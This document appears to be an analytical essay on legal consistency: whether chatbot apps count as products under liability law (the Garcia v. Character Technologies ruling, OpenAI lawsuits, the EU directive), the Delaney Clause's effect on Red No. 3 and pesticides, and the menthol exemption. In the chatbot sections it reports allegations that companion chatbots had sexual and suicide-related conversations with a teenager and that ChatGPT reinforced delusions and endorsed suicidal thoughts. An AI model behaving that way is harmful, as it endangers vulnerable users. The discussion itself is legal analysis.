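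Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so an analogy by itself proves nothing. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander goes further and argues that reasoning by analogy isn't a distinct kind of reasoning. In his view, a judge who seems to reason this way is either applying a principle or relying on intuition.

Sunstein answers that judges can often agree on a modest principle without agreeing on any deep theory behind it. One judge might want Buick to pay because that would reduce accidents, and another because it would be fair to MacPherson, but both can sign the same opinion. He calls these incompletely theorised agreements.

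Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, offer a different defence, arguing that people perceive the similarity first and that a lawyer's training and experience shape the perception, as they presumably do when a doctor recognises a disease. That seems plausible as psychology, but the Cadillac judges were trained lawyers too, and they saw a car as similar to a chair. When experts perceive different similarities, somebody has to state the principle and defend it.

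### Is a chatbot app a product?

MacPherson sued for negligence, so he still had to show that Buick had been careless. Since the 1960s, most American states have also had strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Florida's supreme court adopted this rule and extended it to injured bystanders in 1976, then extended it to companies that lease out products in 1994. Strict liability applies only to products, so for software the main dispute is over what counts as a product.

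Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, mostly ones that imitated characters from Game of Thrones. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. In ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

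The company said its app was a service. The legal text that Florida follows doesn't define "product", but its examples are tangible things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway found that courts generally don't count ideas, words or images as products. For instance, they had rejected product claims over a video game and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured person alleged that it had distracted a driver, because the complaint was about how the app worked and not about its ideas.

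Conway used the same distinction. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design. Garcia alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages or let users exclude indecent content, and that it made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

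This distinction is clear for age checks but much less so for the stutter. The company made a design decision when it chose to make its characters sound human, but users encountered that decision entirely as words. Conway answered that the harmful conversations could only happen because of the alleged design defects. That is reasonable, but it might let a good lawyer describe nearly any harmful output as a defect in the system that produced it.

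The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, because users have a right to receive speech. Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' rights, but she wasn't persuaded that the output was speech. The company's lawyers had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts had protected. She replied that the decision depended on how the chatbots were similar to those things. The company hadn't explained this, she said, and so it had skipped the fourth step in Sunstein's terms.

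Conway did have a possible principle in mind, that speech expresses something. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had wondered in 2024 whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought the chatbots' output looked more like that example, but she left the question open, saying only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

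In 1916, Cardozo had declined to decide whether the maker of a component, such as Buick's wheel supplier, would owe a duty to the driver. The claims against Google raised a similar question. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and computing infrastructure, and Conway held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as the maker of a component.

### What happened next

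Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, called the decision "truly historic". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sceptical blog post, suggested that early wins like this one might be false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry.

So far neither has happened. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so nobody had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of product status as still open. That slightly understates what Conway held, but it is fair about the law as a whole, because a ruling by one federal trial judge doesn't bind any other court.

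In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT to be managed together, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. In April a federal judge declined to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both decisions were procedural, and neither settled whether ChatGPT is a product.

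OpenAI has put that question to another federal court in Florida, where it faces three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued in October 2026 that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of one victim argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

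Plaintiffs may be able to win even if a court does not treat the platform or app as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, and argues that California should now do so. MacPherson also won on negligence, and Conway had allowed Garcia's negligence claim, reasoning that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

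State governments have mostly avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight new suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That charge doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product, because a company can deceive people about a service just as easily.

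### Europe's answer

The European Union settled much of this by statute. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind, lists software as a product. The directive's explanatory recitals include AI systems and cover software whether people install it or use it over the internet. That leaves little room to argue that a chatbot is only a service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

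The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

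Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. So nobody knows yet how courts will apply them to chatbots.

The difficulty about words also remains, because the recitals exclude information from what counts as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the injured person would probably argue that the software was defective, and the developer that the complaint was about information.

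Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems. California and other states have passed their own laws on chatbots and children.

### Product, service or speech

The best argument for calling chatbots products is that the reasons behind MacPherson apply to them. A company builds one system and supplies it to millions of strangers who can't inspect it. The company can test the system before release and fix it afterwards. An accountant or a doctor provides a service by exercising judgement for one client at a time, and it seems odd to put a mass-market app in that category because it isn't a physical object.

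*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, however, that courts have typically viewed software as a service. This view has some merit, since the company runs the system continuously and each user partly determines what it does. But it is a fairly weak defence on its own, because service providers can still be liable for negligence.

The argument about speech is more serious. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California heard the case of two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The book had misled them about poison, much as Winchester's label misled Mary Ann Thomas, but the court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It worried that publishers would publish less if they were liable for every error. Chatbot developers might similarly respond to strict liability by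 refusing to discuss medicine or suicide at all, which would leave some people worse off than if they had received an answer.

The same court said that a navigational chart for pilots could be a product because it is a technical tool like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too. A chatbot is sometimes like the compass and sometimes like the encyclopedia, so asking whether it is a product is too coarse. Examining each alleged defect separately, as Conway did, seems better, even if her distinction is unclear in borderline cases.

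Under that approach, a missing age check is the easiest case for liability, since fixing it doesn't require judging what the chatbot says. The hardest is probably accurate information that a murderer could have found in a library. A tendency to agree with deluded users falls in between. It shows up only in words, but developers can measure it across thousands of test conversations and train the model to do it less, which makes it a bit like the bad wood in MacPherson's wheel.

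Even then, a plaintiff would have to show that the defect caused the harm. In a suit over the death of the teenager Adam Raine, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A jury that found a chatbot to be a product would still have to decide whether those warnings were adequate and whether any change the developer could reasonably have made would have saved him.

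## Food dyes and pesticides under the Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause forbids American food regulators to approve an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress adopted it for food additives in 1958 and for colour additives in 1960. The clause leaves regulators much less freedom than judges had when they extended product liability, because the judges could decide which earlier case a new accident resembled.

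Two inconsistencies arose under the Delaney Clause. Companies could use Red No. 3 in candy but not in lipstick, and the FDA resolved this by extending the ban to food. The rules for some pesticides were also stricter for ketchup than for tomatoes until Congress changed the standard.

### A rule without exceptions

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, proposed the clause after the FDA allowed small quantities of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling on the clause, Judge Mary Schroeder quotes Delaney as saying that the Aramite decision had set a precedent that "opened the door, even if only a little" to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked". This is a slippery slope argument for a strict rule, since he expected one small exception to make the next one easier.

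The science of the time supported him. Expert witnesses told Congress that nobody could yet determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so it made sense to ban them all.

The Delaney Clause applies in addition to the ordinary safety standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". To apply that standard to a colour, the FDA considers how much of it people consume, what related substances they consume, and how large a safety margin to leave. Under the Delaney Clause, regulators can use scientific judgement to decide whether an additive causes cancer in a proper test. If they decide that it does, they can't then consider the dose, the odds of harm or the benefits.

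The FDA tried to relax the Delaney Clause in the 1980s. It approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion and one in 9 million, respectively. In Public Citizen v. Young (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that these risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

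### Red No. 3

The US government first listed Red No. 3 as a food colour in 1907. The cancer evidence came from two lifetime feeding studies in rats that Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. At the highest dose, the dye made up 4% of the rats' diet. Some of the males developed thyroid tumours, but the females did not, and neither did mice, gerbils or dogs in other studies.

According to the Federal Register order of January 2025, the dye probably raises the level of a hormone that stimulates thyroid cells to multiply, and some of those cells may eventually form tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to this effect than people are, and human studies have not shown that the dye consistently changes the hormone's level.

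The FDA estimated that people consume at most 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight per day. The rats showed no relevant thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, although 35.8 divided by 0.25 is about 143. Both exceed the 100-fold margin regulators commonly require when relying on animal data.

The FDA's 1990 ban on Red No. 3 covered cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin, but the dye stayed legal in food and swallowed drugs. In 2008, the consumer group CSPI petitioned the agency to ban eight dyes, including Red No. 3, mainly because of evidence about their effects on children's behaviour. Its next petition, which the FDA filed on 15 November 2022 and is described in the Federal Register's *Filing of Color Additive Petition* (2023), covered only Red No. 3 and relied on the Delaney Clause.

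The narrower petition succeeded. Makers of swallowed drugs have until January 2028 to stop using the dye, a year longer than food makers. Products made with it before the relevant deadline remain legal.

Some of the people who objected told the FDA that the rat tumours were irrelevant to humans, and others that people eat too little of the dye for a ban to do much good. One wanted the agency to consider whether good substitutes existed. The FDA agreed with many of them but answered that the clause left it no choice. In its public statement, the FDA wrote that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". It later rejected an objection from Micro-Tracers, which, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman, uses the dye in tracers that show whether medicated animal feed has been mixed evenly.

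So the FDA extended this ban while denying that it would make anyone safer. In its 2025 order, the agency appealed to consistency with a 2018 decision on synthetic flavourings, rather than with the treatment of lipstick. In 2018 it had revoked its approval of several flavourings under the food additive version of the clause, concluding that the clause applies regardless of the size of the risk or the biological mechanism. The FDA said in the 2025 order that the same must hold for a colour.

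The lipstick decision also mattered because it recorded the FDA's own finding that the dye causes cancer in rats. After that finding, the clause covered candy as much as lipstick. But CSPI could have relied on the rat studies directly.

The 2022 petition and a 2023 California law help explain why the FDA finally acted in 2025. The California law bans Red No. 3 from food from the start of 2027, so companies that sold the same candy nationwide already had to find another colour or leave California. The federal ban therefore cost them less than it would have a few years earlier. The lipstick comparison probably helped the campaign, but it seems to have mattered less than the statute, the petition and the California law.

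### The other dyes

In April 2025, three months after the Red No. 3 order, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the FDA announced a plan to remove petroleum-based dyes from American food. They wanted companies to stop using six common ones (Red 40, Yellow 5, Yellow 6, Blue 1, Blue 2 and Green 3) by the end of 2026. Latham & Watkins' *HHS FDA Announce Plans to Remove Certain Color Additives From Food* (2025) points out that the announcement gave no legal basis for phasing out the most widely used dyes. The FDA planned to revoke its approval of only two others, both with very limited uses: Citrus Red No. 2, for orange skins, and Orange B, for sausage casings.

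Since then, formal actions have mostly removed substances that nobody was using. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) revoked its authorization of Orange B and proposed to do the same for Citrus Red No. 2, because the industry had abandoned both dyes. Beach (2026), in *Deadline looms for comments on regulation regarding food dye*, expected the Citrus Red decision to have virtually no impact. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes Citrus Red No. 2 as possibly carcinogenic to humans, so the FDA might have had a case under the Delaney Clause, but it is easier to show that companies have stopped using a dye than that the dye causes cancer.

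In November 2026 the FDA withdrew permission to use three solvents in making colours from annatto, paprika and turmeric, plant colours of the kind that companies are adopting as they give up synthetic dyes. *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the industry had also largely abandoned these uses. The agency cited cancer evidence for one further use, methylene chloride in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. The FDA has now applied the clause to this ink but not to Red 40.

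The federal government still relies on voluntary promises for the common dyes, which the FDA lists on a public website, according to the food law blog Daily Intake. States have gone further. California passed a law in 2024 that bans the six common dyes in public school food starting at the end of 2027. West Virginia banned those six and Red No. 3 from school meals in August 2025, and its legislature voted to ban them from all food sold in the state starting in 2028. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the wider ban because she found its wording too vague.

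Unlike the evidence against Red No. 3, the evidence against these dyes is mostly about behaviour, not cancer. In 2007, researchers in Southampton, England, gave nearly 300 children drinks with or without mixtures of dyes and a preservative. The mixtures made children slightly more hyperactive on average, but the effect varied with the mixture and the age group, and the researchers couldn't separate the dyes' effect from the preservative's. An FDA advisory panel concluded in 2011 that research had not established a causal link between the dyes and hyperactivity for children in general, and it voted 8 to 6 against recommending a warning label. California's environmental health agency reviewed 25 trials in 2021, found some association in 16 of them, and concluded that the dyes can cause or worsen behavioural problems in some children.

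This evidence is better than the rat studies in one respect, because it comes from children who consumed roughly what children normally consume. But the results are mixed, and the effects are small on average. The evidence does not trigger the Delaney Clause, so to act on it the FDA would have to show that there is no longer a reasonable certainty of no harm. That would require the agency to weigh doses and studies, which the clause let it skip for Red No. 3.

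The Red No. 3 ban is therefore a poor argument for banning Red 40. The statute forced the FDA to ban Red No. 3 even though the agency doesn't think the dye was dangerous, so there is hardly any safety justification to extend to Red 40. That weakens the argument that a government that bans a dye it considers harmless should certainly ban one that may affect children's behaviour. The case for banning Red 40 has to rest on the behavioural evidence alone.

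Timing doesn't help much in identifying the cause either. The federal plan came soon after the Red No. 3 order, but a new administration had taken office in between, with a health secretary who had campaigned against synthetic dyes. California is a slightly more likely case of consistency pressure, because its legislature banned one dye and then restricted six others a year later, but legislators there could also cite the state's own 2021 review.

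Replacing the common dyes is also likely to cost more than replacing Red No. 3, which the FDA believes food makers used less widely than other synthetic colours. Hyslop (2026) reports in *Big Food’s colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality* that the wider shift to natural colours could increase demand for them by up to 500%, which would strain supplies and raise prices.

### Stricter for ketchup than for tomatoes

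Two sections of the same food law applied to pesticides. Under section 408, which Congress enacted in 1954, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops. It could weigh the health risk against the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". Section 409, enacted in 1958, covered food additives and contained the Delaney Clause.

A pesticide residue moved from one section of the law to the other if processing concentrated it above the limit for the raw crop. Suppose the legal limit for a fungicide on grapes is 5 parts per million, and a kilogram of grapes carries 4 milligrams, or 4 parts per million. If the grapes dry into 250 grams of raisins and none of the fungicide is lost, its concentration rises to 16 parts per million. Because that is above the limit for grapes, the law treated the fungicide in the raisins as a food additive.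 If it had ever caused cancer in a proper animal test, the Delaney Clause prohibited it, even though a person who ate the raisins would consume no more of it than a person who ate the grapes they were made from.

The EPA then extended the strict rule to raw crops. Its policy was to refuse a pesticide on the raw crop if it couldn't approve the residue in the processed food. This made its decisions about each crop consistent, but it also subjected fresh tomatoes to a rule that Congress had not applied to them.

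The agency was much less consistent in how it treated old and new pesticides. It used the clause to reject new ones, but by 1987 it had not used it to revoke a single existing limit, usually because it lacked acceptable data on the older chemicals. It could therefore reject a new fungicide with a slight cancer risk while farmers kept spraying an older one with a larger risk. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, called this a paradox in the subtitle of its 1987 study, *Regulating Pesticides in Food*. The study estimated that about 90% of the dietary cancer risk from pesticides came from residues allowed under limits that regulators had set before 1978.

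The EPA had asked for the study, and the committee that wrote it found no scientific reason to treat raw and processed food differently. It then did something unusual in arguments about consistency, which was to compare several ways of being more consistent. Using 28 pesticides that caused or might cause tumours, it estimated how much of the dietary cancer risk each of four rules would remove:

| Rule | Estimated risk removed |
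|---|---|
| No residues on any food | 100% |
| No residues in processed food or on the raw form of the same crops | 55% |
| At most a one-in-a-million risk per pesticide and crop, counting raw and processed food | 98% |
| At most a one-in-a-million risk per pesticide and crop, counting processed food only | 35% |

Strict enforcement of the Delaney Clause would have achieved roughly the 55% in the second row, with 20 percentage points from processed food and 35 from the raw forms of the same crops. It would not have affected the other 45 points, which came from food that had no processed form under EPA guidelines, such as meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables.

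So the more permissive rule would have reduced risk far more because it covered all food. It would also have cost farmers much less than a total ban. Applying the one-in-a-million rule to all food would have removed 98% of the risk by revoking 32% of the legal limits for these pesticides. Banning every residue would have revoked the other 68% to remove the last 2% of the risk.

The National Research Council warned against taking its estimates too literally. It had assumed that every crop carried the maximum legal residue, and some of the inputs could have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. It expected the real reductions to be smaller, but thought the one-in-a-million rule would still perform better.

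It also found that banning pesticides one at a time could increase the total risk. Nine fungicides accounted for about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally replace one with another. If the EPA banned one, farmers might switch to a riskier one. In that case e, which stands for the share of the harm that a rule prevents in the notation used for a fortiori arguments, would be negative.

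### Les v. Reilly

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would now interpret the clause to allow concentrated residues if the cancer risk was negligible. It applied this interpretation to four pesticides it had just found to be carcinogenic: benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. The affected foods included raisins, tomato products and peppermint oil. Opponents petitioned the agency to revoke its permission, and when it refused, they went to a federal appeals court in California.

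The EPA cited the 1987 study to argue that an exception for negligible risks would make the law more sensible. It also argued that Congress hadn't been thinking of pesticides when it passed the clause, but Aramite was a pesticide, which weakened that argument. Schroeder held that the clause was clear and that neither the agency nor the court could improve on its wording. Any change, she wrote, was "for Congress to direct."

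Schroeder also relied on the Washington court's ruling about the two cosmetic dyes. That court had declined to say whether its reasoning applied to food additives as well as colours, but she thought it did, since the wording for both was virtually identical. Like the judges in Volokh's examples, she extended a ruling that the earlier court had been reluctant to extend itself.

The Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reports that industry advocates, and Bush administration officials the year before, thought consumers would lose more than they gained if pesticides with a one-in-a-million risk disappeared. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA then proposed revoking the processed-food limits at issue in the case, but at first left the raw-food limits in place.

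By then the clause covered much more than it had in 1958, although its words hadn't changed. This was an unusual kind of scope creep, because it came mostly from better instruments. Laboratories could now detect some residues at a few parts per trillion, and companies were testing old pesticides to modern standards for the first time. The 1987 study had found 31 processed foods whose existing limits appeared to conflict with the clause, and 778 more that had no such limits but in which carcinogenic pesticides might concentrate. Meanwhile, the original justification had weakened, since scientists no longer thought that every carcinogen was impossible to assess.

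### One standard for pesticides

Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act, which it passed unanimously and President Clinton signed on 3 August 1996. The act removed pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive and moved all residues, on raw and processed food, into a rewritten section 408. The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* corrects the common belief that the act repealed it.

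Farm and food groups wanted the new standard to be "negligible risk". The Clinton administration objected that this was hard to interpret for harms other than cancer, such as birth defects. Congress instead chose "reasonable certainty of no harm", which already applied to non-carcinogenic residues in processed food. For cancer, the House committee expected the EPA to keep treating a one-in-a-million lifetime risk as negligible.

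This was levelling down for processed food, where the permitted cancer risk rose from zero to about one in a million. For raw food, the new law was stricter than the old one because the EPA could no longer freely weigh health against the farm economy. It could allow a higher cancer risk only for existing limits, and only if losing the pesticide would expose consumers to a greater risk or seriously disrupt the food supply. Even then, the risk could be at most twice the safe level over a lifetime and ten times that level in any year.

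EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* lists several other ways the law became stricter. The agency had to add up exposure from food, drinking water and other non-occupational sources, and consider together pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It had to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data supported a different one. It also had to review every existing limit within ten years, which addressed the favourable treatment of old pesticides.

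The law resembles the trades that Volokh recommends, in which each side gives up a rule it likes, but environmental groups may not have given up much. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the Environmental Working Group, estimates that the clause had applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. The industry was probably more worried about the hundreds of uses to which the clause might have been applied next.

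### Why the two mismatches ended differently

The FDA and the EPA each thought the risk at issue was tiny, but under the court rulings neither could make an exception for it. Only Congress could change the standard. It did so for pesticides four years after Les v. Reilly, but it has not done so for colours.

Money is probably a large part of the explanation. Strict enforcement against pesticides threatened several major fruit and vegetable crops, and growers, food processors and chemical companies lobbied for a new law. Red No. 3 had substitutes, and few companies depended on it. A politician who defended it would also have had to tell parents why candy should contain a dye that causes cancer in rats.

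A reasonable argument for this difference in treatment is that fungicides help farmers grow food, whereas a dye only makes food look nicer, so it makes sense to accept a slightly higher risk from a fungicide. But this justifies banning a dye only if the dye carries some risk. If the FDA is right that the tumours seen in rats don't occur in people, the ban on Red No. 3 in food prevents no cancers, and even a modest reformulation cost is a net loss.

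Someone who shares Delaney's worries could answer that a rule without exceptions protects the public when regulators such as the FDA underestimate risks or give in to lobbying. This argument has some force because estimates of small cancer risks are very uncertain. But the 1987 study suggests that a rule without exceptions can protect people less well than a more flexible rule with wider coverage. Such a strict rule can also keep newer, safer products off the market.

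The pesticide reform also created a new inconsistency. A carcinogenic pesticide can remain in food if its lifetime risk is below about one in a million, but a dye that causes cancer in rats can't, even if it poses no risk to people. By the FDA's own finding, Red No. 3 in food meets the standard that Congress chose for pesticides. If Congress had also moved colours out of the Delaney Clause in 1996, the FDA would have had no grounds for its 2025 order.

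## Menthol cigarettes, an exemption that survived

In 2009 the US Congress banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act prohibits any "characterizing flavor" other than tobacco or menthol, such as clove, cherry, chocolate or vanilla. Since then an FDA advisory committee, an international trade tribunal and the FDA itself have found fault with the exemption. The FDA eventually banned Red No. 3 from food, after 35 years, but menthol cigarettes are still on sale in most of the country.

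### Why Congress left menthol out

Congress wanted to stop children from starting to smoke. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 111-58, Part 1* cites brands such as Warm Winter Toffee and Midnight Berry. It found that few adults smoked these regularly, so hardly anyone would suffer if they disappeared. Clove cigarettes had about 0.1% of the American market and came mostly from Indonesia, according to ASIL's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*.

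Menthol cigarettes had more than a quarter of the market, and over 12 million people smoked them, including nearly seven in ten Black smokers. The committee worried that a sudden ban would leave millions of addicted people in withdrawal without medical help, and that some would turn to a black market. It also thought scientists knew too little about menthol's effects. So the act lets the FDA ban menthol later, and the committee urged the agency to address it "as quickly as practicable".

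The committee's first two reasons are about c, the total downside of the rule, which was probably higher for a product that millions of people depended on. The committee didn't claim that menthol was safer than clove. It disputed the unstated premise that the rule would work as well in the new case, which is a respectable way to resist an a fortiori argument.

The exemption also had a political reason. CSP Daily News reports that earlier versions of the bill failed in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2005, partly because of arguments over menthol. Critics called the exemption a concession to the industry. Both explanations could be true, since a product with millions of addicted customers also earns a lot of money for the companies that sell it.

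Menthol's share of the market then grew from 31% in 2010 to 37% in 2019. The ban on other flavours can't explain much of this growth, because so few people had smoked them. Americans were giving up ordinary cigarettes faster than menthol ones. Between 2000 and 2018, consumption fell by 53% for ordinary cigarettes and by 26% for menthol.

### The evidence for a ban

Menthol cools the throat and makes smoke feel less harsh, so new smokers find it easier to continue. It also seems to strengthen nicotine's effects on the brain. The main complaint against menthol is that it leads more people to smoke and keeps them smoking for longer. Tobacco companies have argued that a menthol cigarette is no more toxic than an ordinary one, which may well be true but doesn't address this complaint.

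In March 2011 the FDA's advisory committee on tobacco concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It left the analysis of black market risk to the agency. Two tobacco companies sued, alleging that some committee members had conflicts of interest. A judge barred the FDA from using the report in 2014, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2016.

The FDA published its own evaluation in 2013. It found that menthol was likely associated with more people starting to smoke, greater dependence and less success in quitting, particularly among African Americans. A later review of research up to April 2021 reached similar conclusions. The evidence on quitting is more mixed for smokers in general than for Black smokers.

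In May 2022 the agency formally proposed a ban, in FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Menthol in Cigarettes* (2022). It relied partly on two simulations of how many deaths a ban would prevent. The more detailed one, which Levy and colleagues published in 2021, worked like this:

1. They used national surveys to project smoking and vaping from 2021 to 2060 without a ban. They assumed that menthol smokers were 20% less likely to quit than other smokers.
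2. They asked eleven experts what people would do if menthol disappeared. Among menthol smokers aged 35 to 54, the experts expected about 55% to be smoking something two years later, compared with 75% without a ban. Roughly half of the difference came from people giving up tobacco and half from people switching to products such as e-cigarettes.
3. They put these answers into the model. By 2060, smoking was 15% less common than without a ban, and there had been 654,000 fewer premature deaths.

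When the researchers assumed that menthol cigarettes were no harder to quit than ordinary ones, the figure fell to 461,000. For an older simulation, from 2011, researchers assumed that 10%, 20% or 30% of menthol smokers would quit and that the same share of future menthol smokers would never start. The estimates ranged from 324,000 deaths averted over 40 years at 10% to 634,000 at 30%.

The FDA combined the two studies into a range of 324,000 to 654,000. The low end comes from an assumption in one study and the high end is the main estimate of the other, so the range is not a margin of error. The ban would still be worth having if the true number were much smaller, because the agency's lowest estimate of the yearly benefits, $102 billion, is about 170 times its highest estimate of the yearly costs.

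Those costs exclude the revenue that tobacco companies and governments would lose, which the FDA counted as a transfer to consumers. This is standard in economics, but a company will fight just as hard to keep the revenue however it is classified.

### Indonesia's complaint

Indonesia challenged the clove ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in April 2010. WTO rules allow a country to regulate products for health reasons, but it must treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. Indonesia argued that its clove cigarettes were "like" menthol cigarettes, most of which were made in the United States.

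The United States replied that people smoke menthol cigarettes mainly to satisfy an addiction and clove cigarettes mainly for pleasure. A WTO panel rejected this argument in 2011. On appeal by the United States, the Appellate Body disagreed with some of the panel's reasoning but upheld the result in April 2012. ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban* explains that the Appellate Body relied on the panel's finding that young people regard the two as similar "for purposes of starting to smoke".

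The remaining question was whether a legitimate reason explained the different treatment. In the key paragraph of the ruling, reproduced in *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), the Appellate Body noted that the United States had banned clove because it masks the harshness of tobacco and so appeals to beginners, but that menthol does the same thing. The Appellate Body also doubted that a menthol ban would cause mass withdrawal or smuggling, since smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still get it from ordinary cigarettes.

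This is a good answer to the worry about withdrawal, but it also weakens the case for the ban a little. Menthol smokers who switch to ordinary cigarettes avoid withdrawal but gain hardly any health benefit, so the ban does less harm and less good as more of them switch. The argument about children doesn't have this problem, since someone who never starts smoking has no addiction to satisfy.

The panel had accepted that the clove ban served a legitimate purpose, and Indonesia didn't appeal that finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO*. The WTO objected to banning clove cigarettes while exempting menthol. *U.S. will comply with WTO decision by moving to ban menthol additives*, from the anti-smoking group ASH, says the United States could either ban menthol or allow clove to meet the 24 July 2013 compliance deadline.

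It did neither. On the day of the deadline, the FDA published a request for information about menthol. American officials insisted in USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement* (2014) that "no reasonable compliance scenario" would involve weakening the flavour ban. They also argued, in USTR's *United States* (2014), that further research had shown a legitimate difference between menthol and clove. That argument was awkward because the FDA's own evaluation had just linked menthol to the problem the flavour ban was supposed to prevent.

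Indonesia asked the WTO for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions, but the two governments settled in October 2014. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding*, Indonesia dropped its request. In return, the United States promised to:

- consider giving Indonesian wiring harnesses for vehicles preferential tariffs;
- refrain, for the time being, from challenging Indonesia's restrictions on exporting mineral ores;
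- avoid discriminating unjustifiably against Indonesian cigars.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that Indonesia had given up the case "in exchange for nothing". But Indonesia may have had little left to gain from it. JD Supra reported that Indonesian manufacturers had begun selling clove cigarettes in the United States as cigars, which the flavour ban didn't cover.

A tribunal accepted the consistency argument, but neither rule changed. One reason is that Indonesia wanted to sell cigarettes, and a menthol ban would have done little for its clove industry. A government that complains about unequal treatment for commercial reasons can accept some other benefit instead, which a health group can't really do.

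### The proposal and its withdrawal

In 2013, health groups petitioned the FDA to ban menthol. The agency replied that the issues were complex. In 2020 the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council and other groups sued over the delay, and in April 2021 the FDA agreed to propose a ban.

The proposal received about 175,000 public comments. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that Rutgers University researchers found 97% of them were form letters opposing the ban, and that nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns by the tobacco companies Altria and Reynolds American. The Biden administration missed its deadlines in August 2023 and March 2024, then postponed the rule indefinitely in April 2024. The health secretary, Xavier Becerra, said "there are still more conversations to have".

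The Examination suggests that the letters worked, but Joe Biden's re-election campaign seems at least as good an explanation. He needed the support of Black voters, and about 80% of those who smoke choose menthol. The letters did give the administration a reason to offer in public, but agencies normally consider the content of comments, not their number.

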